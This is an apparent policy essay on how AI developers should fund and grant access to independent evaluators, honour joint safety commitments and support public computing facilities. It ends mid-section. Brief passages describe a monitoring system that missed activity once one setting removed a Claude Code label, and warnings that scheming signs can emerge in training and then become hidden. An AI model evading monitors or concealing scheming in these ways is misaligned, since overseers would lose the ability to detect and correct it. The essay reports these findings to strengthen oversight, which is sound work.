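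Developers can safely ask for a law together. American courts generally protect rivals that jointly lobby the government, and even the four plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit against AI developers don't object to such lobbying, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. If Congress required a month of testing before release, developers would not need to make an agreement with their competitors.

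### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers have made joint promises several times, which gives some evidence of how far A can trust B. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included having outsiders test their models and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

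Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros could reflect secrecy, since a company may protect its weights well and say little about how. But for the assurance problem, secrecy is nearly as bad as failing to protect the weights, because a rival can't rely on a promise it can't check.

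At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. Twelve had done so when Stelling and colleagues assessed their frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many of the commitments used phrases like "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification.

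These scores measure documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. Siméon Campos, who worked on the assessment, also led the proposal that supplied its criteria. The comparison between companies is more informative than the low marks. A developer that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Each of those practices was therefore feasible for at least one company in the same market, which makes it harder for the others to blame competition for not adopting them.

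### The White House accord of 2026

The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six American companies signed on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated the draft, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the commitments of 2023, did not sign, although their heads attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord.

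*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from getting into other people's systems. An internal team should make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is at least aimed at a real gap, since seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment had scored zero on internal audit.

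The original accord had no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in October and began 120 days of work. That work should finish around mid-February.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

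All of this remains voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, a gap that Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. (Desai's company sells such assessments, so it stands to gain from stricter rules, but the gap is there.)

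The dates are still an improvement, because in January outsiders can ask each of the six signatories to name its auditor, and the answer will be easier to check than a promise to take security seriously. A signatory that has hired an auditor will also have some evidence about whether its rivals are keeping their commitments.

Trump's phrase is accurate in that promises do bind people morally. The six companies made theirs without waiting for Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer, so they can't cite those companies as a reason for breaking them. But each company promised only to pay for checks on itself. None of them agreed to fund a shared testing body, and A and B would still have to cover C's 7.5.

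## What developers owe evaluation bodies: money and access without control

Under the White House accord, each of the six companies will choose its own external auditor, pay it and decide what it may examine. An evaluator needs money, and it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. But a developer that supplies money and access can threaten to withdraw them, and an evaluator that fears this has a reason to be lenient.

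If a developer owes the public a check on the risk it creates, it doesn't fulfil that duty by funding an evaluation it can control. A driver who has to get his brakes tested can't meet that requirement by paying a friend to sign the certificate. So the developer has to provide the money and access the evaluator needs and give up the influence that would normally come with them.

### When the company being judged pays the judge

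In finance, issuer-pays is an arrangement in which the company being judged chooses and pays its judge. Its best-known failure came before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, who couldn't inspect every loan and relied on grades from credit rating agencies. The banks paid for those grades. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. Agencies gave top grades to securities full of risky mortgages, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

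Nobody had to take a bribe for this to happen, since a strict agency simply lost business to a lenient one. Shopping around can mislead people even if every judge is honest. Suppose tests are imperfect, so that an evaluator passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can quietly hire n evaluators and publish only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

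as long as the evaluators make their mistakes independently. That is 20 per cent with one evaluator, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. A rule that companies must publish every evaluation they commission would solve this problem, but an evaluator that wanted repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

An evaluator's conflict of interest grows when it sells other services to the same client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would stop evaluators from selling developers advice on fixing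 the faults they find.

Issuer-pays doesn't always fail. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and most audited accounts are probably honest. But financial auditors apply established rules, and people can often tell afterwards whether they followed them. AI evaluators have few such rules, and a danger they miss may not become apparent for years. They also have very few possible clients. An accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one over a harsh report, but an evaluator that could work for only five frontier developers would lose a fifth of its market.

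### Paying through a pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a pooled fund run by an administrator that none of them controls. Suppose a legislature has created such a fund, and the imaginary developer C, which is small but reckless, has a new model for it to check.

The administrator collects a fee from C in advance, based on how much work C's models are likely to need. C has to pay even if it disliked the last report. A public body approves the administrator's budget and fees, and independent accountants check the administrator's books every year.

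C doesn't choose its evaluator. A separate oversight body has already decided which organisations are qualified, and those that want the job submit plans explaining what they would test, how, and what evidence they would need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects the weak plans before it compares prices. C may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but not that the evaluator is strict.

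The administrator then pays the evaluator in stages, for example when the evaluator has collected its data and when it delivers the final assessment. The evaluator gets the same amount whether C passes or fails, and no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would give it a reason to exaggerate.

When the evaluator finishes, it sends the full report to C and the oversight body. Businesses that use the model learn what is relevant to their use, and the public gets a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. C can reply to the report and fix the faults, but it can't suppress the findings.

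If C refuses to hand over some of its records, an arbitration authority decides whether the evaluator needs them, and its decision is binding. If C thinks the findings are wrong, the administrator can appoint a panel of other evaluators and pay it from a reserve that C can't block. An evaluator that still hasn't seen enough can report that the evidence was insufficient. This rule is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it stops a developer from passing by withholding information, and evaluators could adopt it now without any fund.

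A developer can reasonably worry about giving evaluators it didn't choose access to its most secret systems. Under the proposal, the oversight body would check evaluators' security first, and an evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its approval and face legal action. The developer could also hire additional evaluators of its own choice, as long as it didn't present their work as a substitute for the assigned evaluator's.

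Under the fund, evaluators would have to please the administrator instead of the developers. This is an improvement, because the administrator doesn't profit when C passes. But politicians could pressure the administrator or the bodies above it, as some people fear they are doing to the American testing centre. A single buyer might also favour one style of testing until every evaluator worked the same way. The proposal reserves some money for new methods and new evaluators, which would help. Most of the bodies it needs don't exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge.

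### Arrangements in other industries

Their proposal borrows from six existing arrangements, none of which does everything they want.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What limits the payers' control | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight board | listed companies and brokers, by law | the board inspects auditors' work | companies still choose and pay their auditors |
| UK skilled-person review | the financial firm under review | the regulator can order a review and appoint the reviewer | it happens only when the regulator asks for it |
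| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta can't take the money back | Meta decides whether to add more |
| International Accord | clothing brands that sign, on a sliding scale | many brands share the cost | brands can refuse to sign |
| Health Effects Institute | the US government and vehicle makers | committees independent of the funders judge the research | both funders have to keep paying |
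| US drug-review fees | drug companies, by law | a public agency decides whether a drug is safe | the companies run the trials that the agency reviews |

The audit board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse, is an important model for the proposed fund, but it supervises a market in which companies still hire and pay their own auditors. If legislators copied only the board, C would still choose its own evaluator, though only from those the board had inspected. The skilled-person review has a similar gap, because the British regulator can let the firm appoint the reviewer.

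Drug-review fees come closer to solving the problem, since a company that dislikes the Food and Drug Administration can't take its drug to a rival agency. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated with the industry over terms such as how fast it will complete reviews. A compulsory fee keeps a single company from buying a favorable decision, but the industry as a whole can still influence how the agency works.

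The International Accord, which pays for safety work in textile and clothing factories, is voluntary. It grew out of an agreement that brands signed in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Koivula and Tlaie describe an older case in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a boiler inspection association after an explosion at a brewery in 1865. Companies can evidently set up shared inspection without a law, but in both cases they did so only after a fatal accident.

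Koivula and Tlaie would like AI companies to act sooner. They propose an assessment fund to which each leading company would give perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors would have to rotate between companies. The formula is simple, and the money would grow with the industry. But capital spending mostly measures a company's size. In the earlier example, C creates nearly half of the risk but would pay very little under this formula, and it might pay nothing because the proposal relies on voluntary commitment.

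The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Voluntary industry fees would finance the system. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so they want private auditors to do the technical work while the government supervises. This might protect individual audits from politics, but it wouldn't fully protect the clearinghouse, which would itself be a federal body and would decide which auditors get the work.

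Both proposals take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, which matters more than the exact fee. But a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so only a compulsory fund would reliably reach C.

### What developers have paid for so far

The nearest thing to a pooled fund in AI is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of over $10 million that has made two rounds of grants. One large company following Koivula and Tlaie's formula might give that much in a year.

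The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money since then, which puts developers' own staff in charge. This is less worrying because the fund pays for research and for building tests, not for verdicts on particular models. It would be a serious problem if the Forum paid for audits of its own members in the same way.

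Anthropic expects to spend far more money on a different kind of arrangement. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, testing its models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, though not all of it will necessarily go to Accenture in fees.

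In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources and will fund the work directly only because neither exists yet.

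That is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay now, but it doesn't explain why it chose Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) and Accenture formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. TechInformed reported that Anthropic called this its largest deployment of the tool.

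As a customer, Accenture wants to know whether Claude is safe, and it understands how businesses use AI, which many specialist evaluators don't. But it also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a report that frightened those clients would hurt its sales.

Anthropic later published its own criteria for evaluators, writing in October that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might well meet the criterion on financial dependence. It takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so even the whole $200 million would be about 0.3 per cent of its revenue. The criterion excludes evaluators that need the developer's money to survive, but not those that share the developer's interest in selling the product.

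METR, by contrast, refuses AI companies' money, so donors pay for checks on risks that the companies create. Under the argument from risk, the companies still owe that money. METR has good reason not to accept it directly, but a developer could respect that decision and pay the same amount into a fund that supports evaluators in general.

### What access changes

Developers can pool their money but not access, because only the company itself can show outsiders its unreleased models and internal records. The most generous form of access is to embed evaluators in the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) prefer evaluators to work in the company's offices, where they can easily talk to staff and the company can better protect its secrets. Nuclear plants and large American banks have long had resident inspectors.

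Evaluators with internal access can find faults that nobody could find by chatting with a model. During METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, the researcher found that one monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting removed the label, so the monitor missed the activity.

But even evaluators on site can lack what they need. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI did agree to extra visits after the first two days proved too short.

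Evaluators may also need access to a model before it is finished. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research has warned that signs of scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, so a test of the final model could miss them. Apollo suggests that evaluators could start by giving developers tests to run on their partly trained models. This would reveal fewer secrets than giving evaluators access to the whole training process, but evaluators would have to trust developers to run the tests properly.

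METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how unpublished evidence can change a verdict. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards or training. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out.

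METR had much wider access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on AI systems that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic deserves credit in both cases for showing outsiders evidence that could embarrass it, and they published unwelcome conclusions. However, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and its comments led to minor changes but none to the conclusions. A veto still does harm, because readers can't know about the reviews that a company has blocked. If a developer commissions ten reviews, five favourable and five critical,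 and blocks four of the critical ones, the public will see five favourable reviews and one critical one.

Anthropic has since given up the veto for its embedded evaluators. Six people from METR now work inside the company and can publish their conclusions without its consent, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But the company can still redact, and it explained its heavy redactions in METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic by saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who worries about a race. But METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers' opinions would have been especially useful.

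Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to check a company's claims against. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. This is a good objection to the short public statement in Kalkar and colleagues' plan, because people would have to trust a judgement that experts don't yet know how to make reliably.

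Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. This seems about right, but an oversight body should also see the full version, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. Then at least one outsider could notice if the evaluator had misread the evidence or the developer had redacted something merely because it was embarrassing.

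A developer can also influence a report without redacting anything. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

If Anthropic threw METR out, METR could announce it, and the publicity would hurt Anthropic. Gyges therefore goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But publicity protects less against slow replies, missing files or a contract that quietly ends. So a developer that owes access should grant it for a fixed period, explain each refusal in writing and let the evaluator publish the explanation.

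### Who counts as independent

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Rumman Chowdhury, who is one of Kalkar's co-authors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

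1. Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. The developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
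4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture's arrangement seems to fail the first condition, because its other business with Anthropic is significant. Anthropic does better on the second condition, since it also works with METR and SecureBio. The fourth condition is the hardest for a developer to meet alone. A developer can promise to keep paying a critic, but the critic will know that the promise came from the company it is criticising. A pooled fund would solve this.

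The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit Transluce have begun to use. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies the AI industry's ties to academic research, thinks all this creates only an appearance of independence. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the connections between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organization. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest,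 which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a follow-up published five days later, lists loopholes in AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left or have a job offer. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a rival developer from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but Goodfire might gain if OpenAI looked bad.

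In his most striking example, one of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its report, so the fault is in the checklist. The example also reflects badly on Anthropic, which could have postponed the talks, whoever started them.

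Bak-Coleman's evidence shows many ties but no skewed result, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's monitoring are some evidence against a skew. He would reply that public trust matters as well as truth, and an evaluator nobody trusts is indeed of little use. But his standard is very hard to meet at present because few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at a developer. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical and undesirable. They prefer disclosure, rotation between assignments and a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Brundage and colleagues add a public register of conflicts of interest.

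These rules also have drawbacks. A new evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems, and people may not want a job that limits where they can work next. But a developer can adopt its half of the cooling-off rule immediately by refusing to hire anyone who has assessed it in, say, the past year.

The criticism of donors is harder to answer with rules about staff. If evaluators shouldn't take money from developers, or from charities whose donors own shares in developers, few wealthy donors who care about the subject remain, and most of the money would have to come from governments or compulsory fees. So although Bak-Coleman is criticizing the evaluators, his criticism is also a good argument for making developers pay into a fund.

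### Official approval of evaluators

Three 2026 laws are meant to identify competent evaluators. California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Its companion, AB 1405, gives AI auditors until 2029 to join a state register. Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which officials can approve up to five organisations. Companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

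Approval should keep out incompetent evaluators. It also gives a small evaluator a way to prove itself without spending years building a reputation. But the government had also approved the rating agencies that failed before 2008. That approval gave investors another reason to trust their grades, while the banks still chose and paid the agencies.

California's designation doesn't change who pays either. Under Connecticut's scheme, a pass could help a company in court, which gives companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator if they can choose among the five. Even Illinois, which will make audits compulsory and requires auditors to be financially independent, expects each developer to hire its own auditor. It is hard to see how an auditor can be fully independent of a company that decides each year whether to hire it again.

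The states could fix much of this by assigning evaluators instead of only approving them. They could also make approval depend on evaluators' past work. Kalkar and colleagues want the oversight body to recheck the most important evaluations, any that attract credible complaints, and a random selection of others. They also want it to withdraw approval from evaluators that repeatedly make mistakes.

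### What a developer can do before there is a fund

Anthropic is right that nobody has set up a pooled fund for this work, but a developer can give up much of its control without one. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' agreement. Meta could still let the money run out, but it can't punish the board for a single decision by stopping its pay.

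An AI developer could fund its evaluators the same way. It would pay several years' fees into a trust, let trustees from outside the industry choose the evaluators, and agree in advance that any remaining money would go to a pooled fund if a legislature created one. Anthropic's planned $200 million a year is about nine times what Meta's trust had available, so a small part of it would be enough to start.

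A rival's refusal to contribute is a poor excuse for not letting somebody else choose the evaluator. If C won't pay for shared tests, A's bill may go up, but giving up the choice of evaluator adds hardly any cost. The main disadvantage is that A may get a harsh report while C gets a gentle one from a firm C chose, and careless customers will compare only the results. A can reduce this problem by publishing the terms of its evaluation with the findings, including who chose the evaluator, who paid and what A redacted, and by asking C to do the same.

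## What developers owe shared computing facilities

Public computing facilities are a hard case for the view that developers owe support to the shared institutions they benefit from. These facilities give time on specialised chips to people such as a hospital researcher who wants to train a model to read scans, and frontier developers seldom use the machines themselves. Developers have a more obvious connection to testing bodies, which examine their models.

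### What the facilities offer

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) works like a lending scheme. Federal agencies and companies offer computing time, data and models, and researchers and teachers apply to use them. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The National Science Foundation has now awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to help make the scheme permanent. The award covers operations but not research or new machines (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so NAIRR will still depend on what others lend it.

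California's version, CalCompute, is still only a plan. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, calls for a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster and report by January 1, 2027. But this part of the law, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, takes effect only once the legislature funds it. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, was still waiting for the money, and nobody had appointed the 14 members.

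Britain's AI Research Resource is free for British researchers, smaller companies and public bodies. In April 2026 it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). A newer Cambridge system, Zenith, opened to early users in August. The government also plans a £750 million machine that would need 20 to 30 megawatts of power by 2029-30, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). (DSIT is the British science and technology department.)

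The EU has chosen 19 sites for its AI factories, which combine supercomputers with training and technical help, mainly for startups and other small firms. The largest are expected to have about 25,000 advanced processors each, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Council of the EU says the EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running the computers.

| Facility | Computing power | Public money | Company contributions |
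|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | equal to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the pilot | $35 million for operations over five years, plus agencies' own machines | $30 million in support from Nvidia, $20 million in credits from Microsoft, smaller gifts from others |
| CalCompute (California) | none yet | none by May 2026 | the law allows private donations |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | about 6,500 chips in April 2026, before Zenith | up to £2 billion for all public computing until 2030 | five hardware suppliers are partners |
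| AI factories (EU) | up to about 25,000 processors at the largest sites | about €10 billion for factories and supercomputers, 2021-2027 | three private members sit on EuroHPC's board |

The figure of 5,000 H100s for the NAIRR pilot comes from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which considers that far too few. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 340 times the pilot's capacity. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100s when it joined NAIRR. That is enough to run 114 of the chips for a year, or OpenAI's estimated capacity for about 35 minutes.

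The gap is still growing. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged to get 457 megawatts of capacity from one supplier (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), at least 15 times what the planned British machine will need. SpaceXAI was planning to add 660,000 chips in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*), about a hundred times as many as the British scheme had in April.

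### What a frontier developer gains

If frontier developers benefit from these facilities, they do so indirectly, most obviously by hiring people who trained on them. The NAIRR pilot has supported about 6,000 students, according to NSF, and some of them will probably end up at OpenAI or Anthropic. But hospitals and banks will hire others, and those employers don't seem to owe NAIRR a fee. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that when many employers want the same skill, they bid up the pay of people who have it, so the workers keep most of the benefit of their training. A developer that pays an engineer a very large salary is therefore already paying something for her training.

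Published methods are a better example. If an academic publishes a cheaper way to train models, every developer can use it. A developer whose engineers read the paper and adopt the method has accepted a benefit, even on the stricter versions of fair play. But taxpayers funded the work knowing that anyone could read it, so it looks like a gift. Researchers may still have a cooperative scheme among themselves, in which they publish their own results and expect others to do the same. A company that uses their papers and keeps all its own findings secret is taking advantage of them. It therefore owes publications of its own, at least where these wouldn't help attackers, and giving money to a supercomputer centre wouldn't really make up for withholding them.

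Outside researchers can also replicate safety results. Suppose a developer announces that a training method stops models from deceiving their users. If a university team gets the same result on a different model, the developer gains credibility it couldn't have produced itself. If the team finds that the method fails, the developer may lose customers, but the public is better off for knowing. The developer's benefit can't be the reason to support replication, because replication is most useful to everyone else when the developer was wrong.

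Some effects of shared computing facilities are bad for established developers. A CalMatters (2025) commentary defended CalCompute as a public option, comparable to the US Postal Service, that would help startups enter the market and offset the power of monopolies. If CalCompute worked as intended, OpenAI would face more competitors. It might then be worse off overall, in which case it would have no obligation under most versions of the fair play principle.

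Startups benefit much more directly. Companies that get investment from Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to a million chip-hours in Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is more than a week's use of all 5,448 chips. In return, they owe honest use of the time and whatever else they agreed to, which is much less than a share of the machine's cost. The government chose to give the time away, and because the fund invests in these companies, the public can share in their success. Both facts reduce the duty that fair play would otherwise seem to place most heavily on the companies least able to pay.

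Europe's planned gigafactories could change this. These are much larger sites, led by industry, from which public bodies will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven of them and lists training frontier models among their uses. Lockwood thinks they look more like a subsidy for private companies than a traditional public resource. On the terms Lockwood describes, though, the companies would pay about two-thirds of the capital cost and all the running costs. A frontier developer that trained a model at a subsidised site would benefit directly, so it should pay the full price of the time it uses unless the public gets something in return.

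### Companies with computing power to spare

If the duty to contribute depends on ability to help, it falls on different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. One per cent of that would be 50,000, ten times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot.

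OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. If Anthropic gives away an hour on a rented chip, it loses what it paid for that hour, while a cloud company that gives away an hour on an idle chip loses little more than the cost of the electricity. So the companies that can donate computing time most cheaply are often the ones that frontier developers rent from. Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer, but it rents much of its computing power to other companies, so Google DeepMind can't simply give that power away.

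Being able to help doesn't by itself create a duty; someone must also be entitled to the help. As an example of what the British scheme has achieved, DSIT cites Astronomical AI, a small company that used the Bristol machine to develop tools for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy. This is valuable work, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would owe the company chips. Governments have good reasons to fund medical research, and they can pay for it by taxing OpenAI along with everyone else.

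Developers have a stronger duty to support research on whether a model's safeguards work than to support other work at shared computing facilities, because this research helps protect people from the risks that developers impose on them. A developer of dangerous models therefore owes some support for the safety research that these facilities make possible, but not for everything else they do.

The distinction limits how much OpenAI owes. If a tenth of a facility's work concerns AI safety, developers might owe a tenth of its budget, and they could reasonably refuse to pay the rest. This limit holds even though OpenAI would in effect be supporting the other work too, because if it pays for the safety projects, the facility can spend the money it saves on lung scans.

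### Whether buying chips harms everyone else

Developers might also owe something if their purchases make hardware more expensive. When AI companies order a large share of the chips that factories can make, public computing facilities and all other buyers have to compete for the rest. If the price of a machine rises by a quarter, a fixed budget buys a fifth less computing power.

A developer that buys chips makes other buyers worse off for its own gain, as a family does when it outbids another for a house. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches people only through prices. When one buyer's demand raises a price, the other buyers lose money but the sellers gain it. Pollution is different because the neighbours' lost health doesn't go to anybody. Higher prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, although these take years to open. On Heath's view,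 bidding for scarce chips is ordinary competition, like hiring away an evaluator's staff, rather than the kind of damage that developers have a duty to avoid.

The standard defence of bidding up prices, that it is efficient, is weaker when the losers are poor. Phones and data centres both use memory chips, so heavy demand from AI companies could raise the price of the cheapest phones. A memory manufacturer's profits wouldn't help someone who could no longer afford a first smartphone. This serious harm would be a reason for governments to tax the winners and help the losers, wherever the winners made their money. It wouldn't show that a developer did wrong by paying the market price, or that the developer owes compensation to a supercomputer centre in particular.

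It would also be hard to bill the right companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Banks, advertisers and governments buy it too, and so do the public facilities, so the British machine will add a little to demand.

Buying hardware can count as damage when the purpose is to keep it from others. A developer might order more chips than it can use so that a rival can't have them, or get a manufacturer to promise not to supply universities. It would then profit from the shortage rather than from anything it makes with the chips. A long supply agreement isn't enough to prove that purpose, since it is a normal precaution for a company that will need the chips.

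A shortage would also affect which contributions are useful. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, cash mostly helps a facility outbid other buyers. If a developer instead gives time on chips it already has, researchers gain computing power and the developer gives up the same amount.

### Cash, hardware, credits and model access

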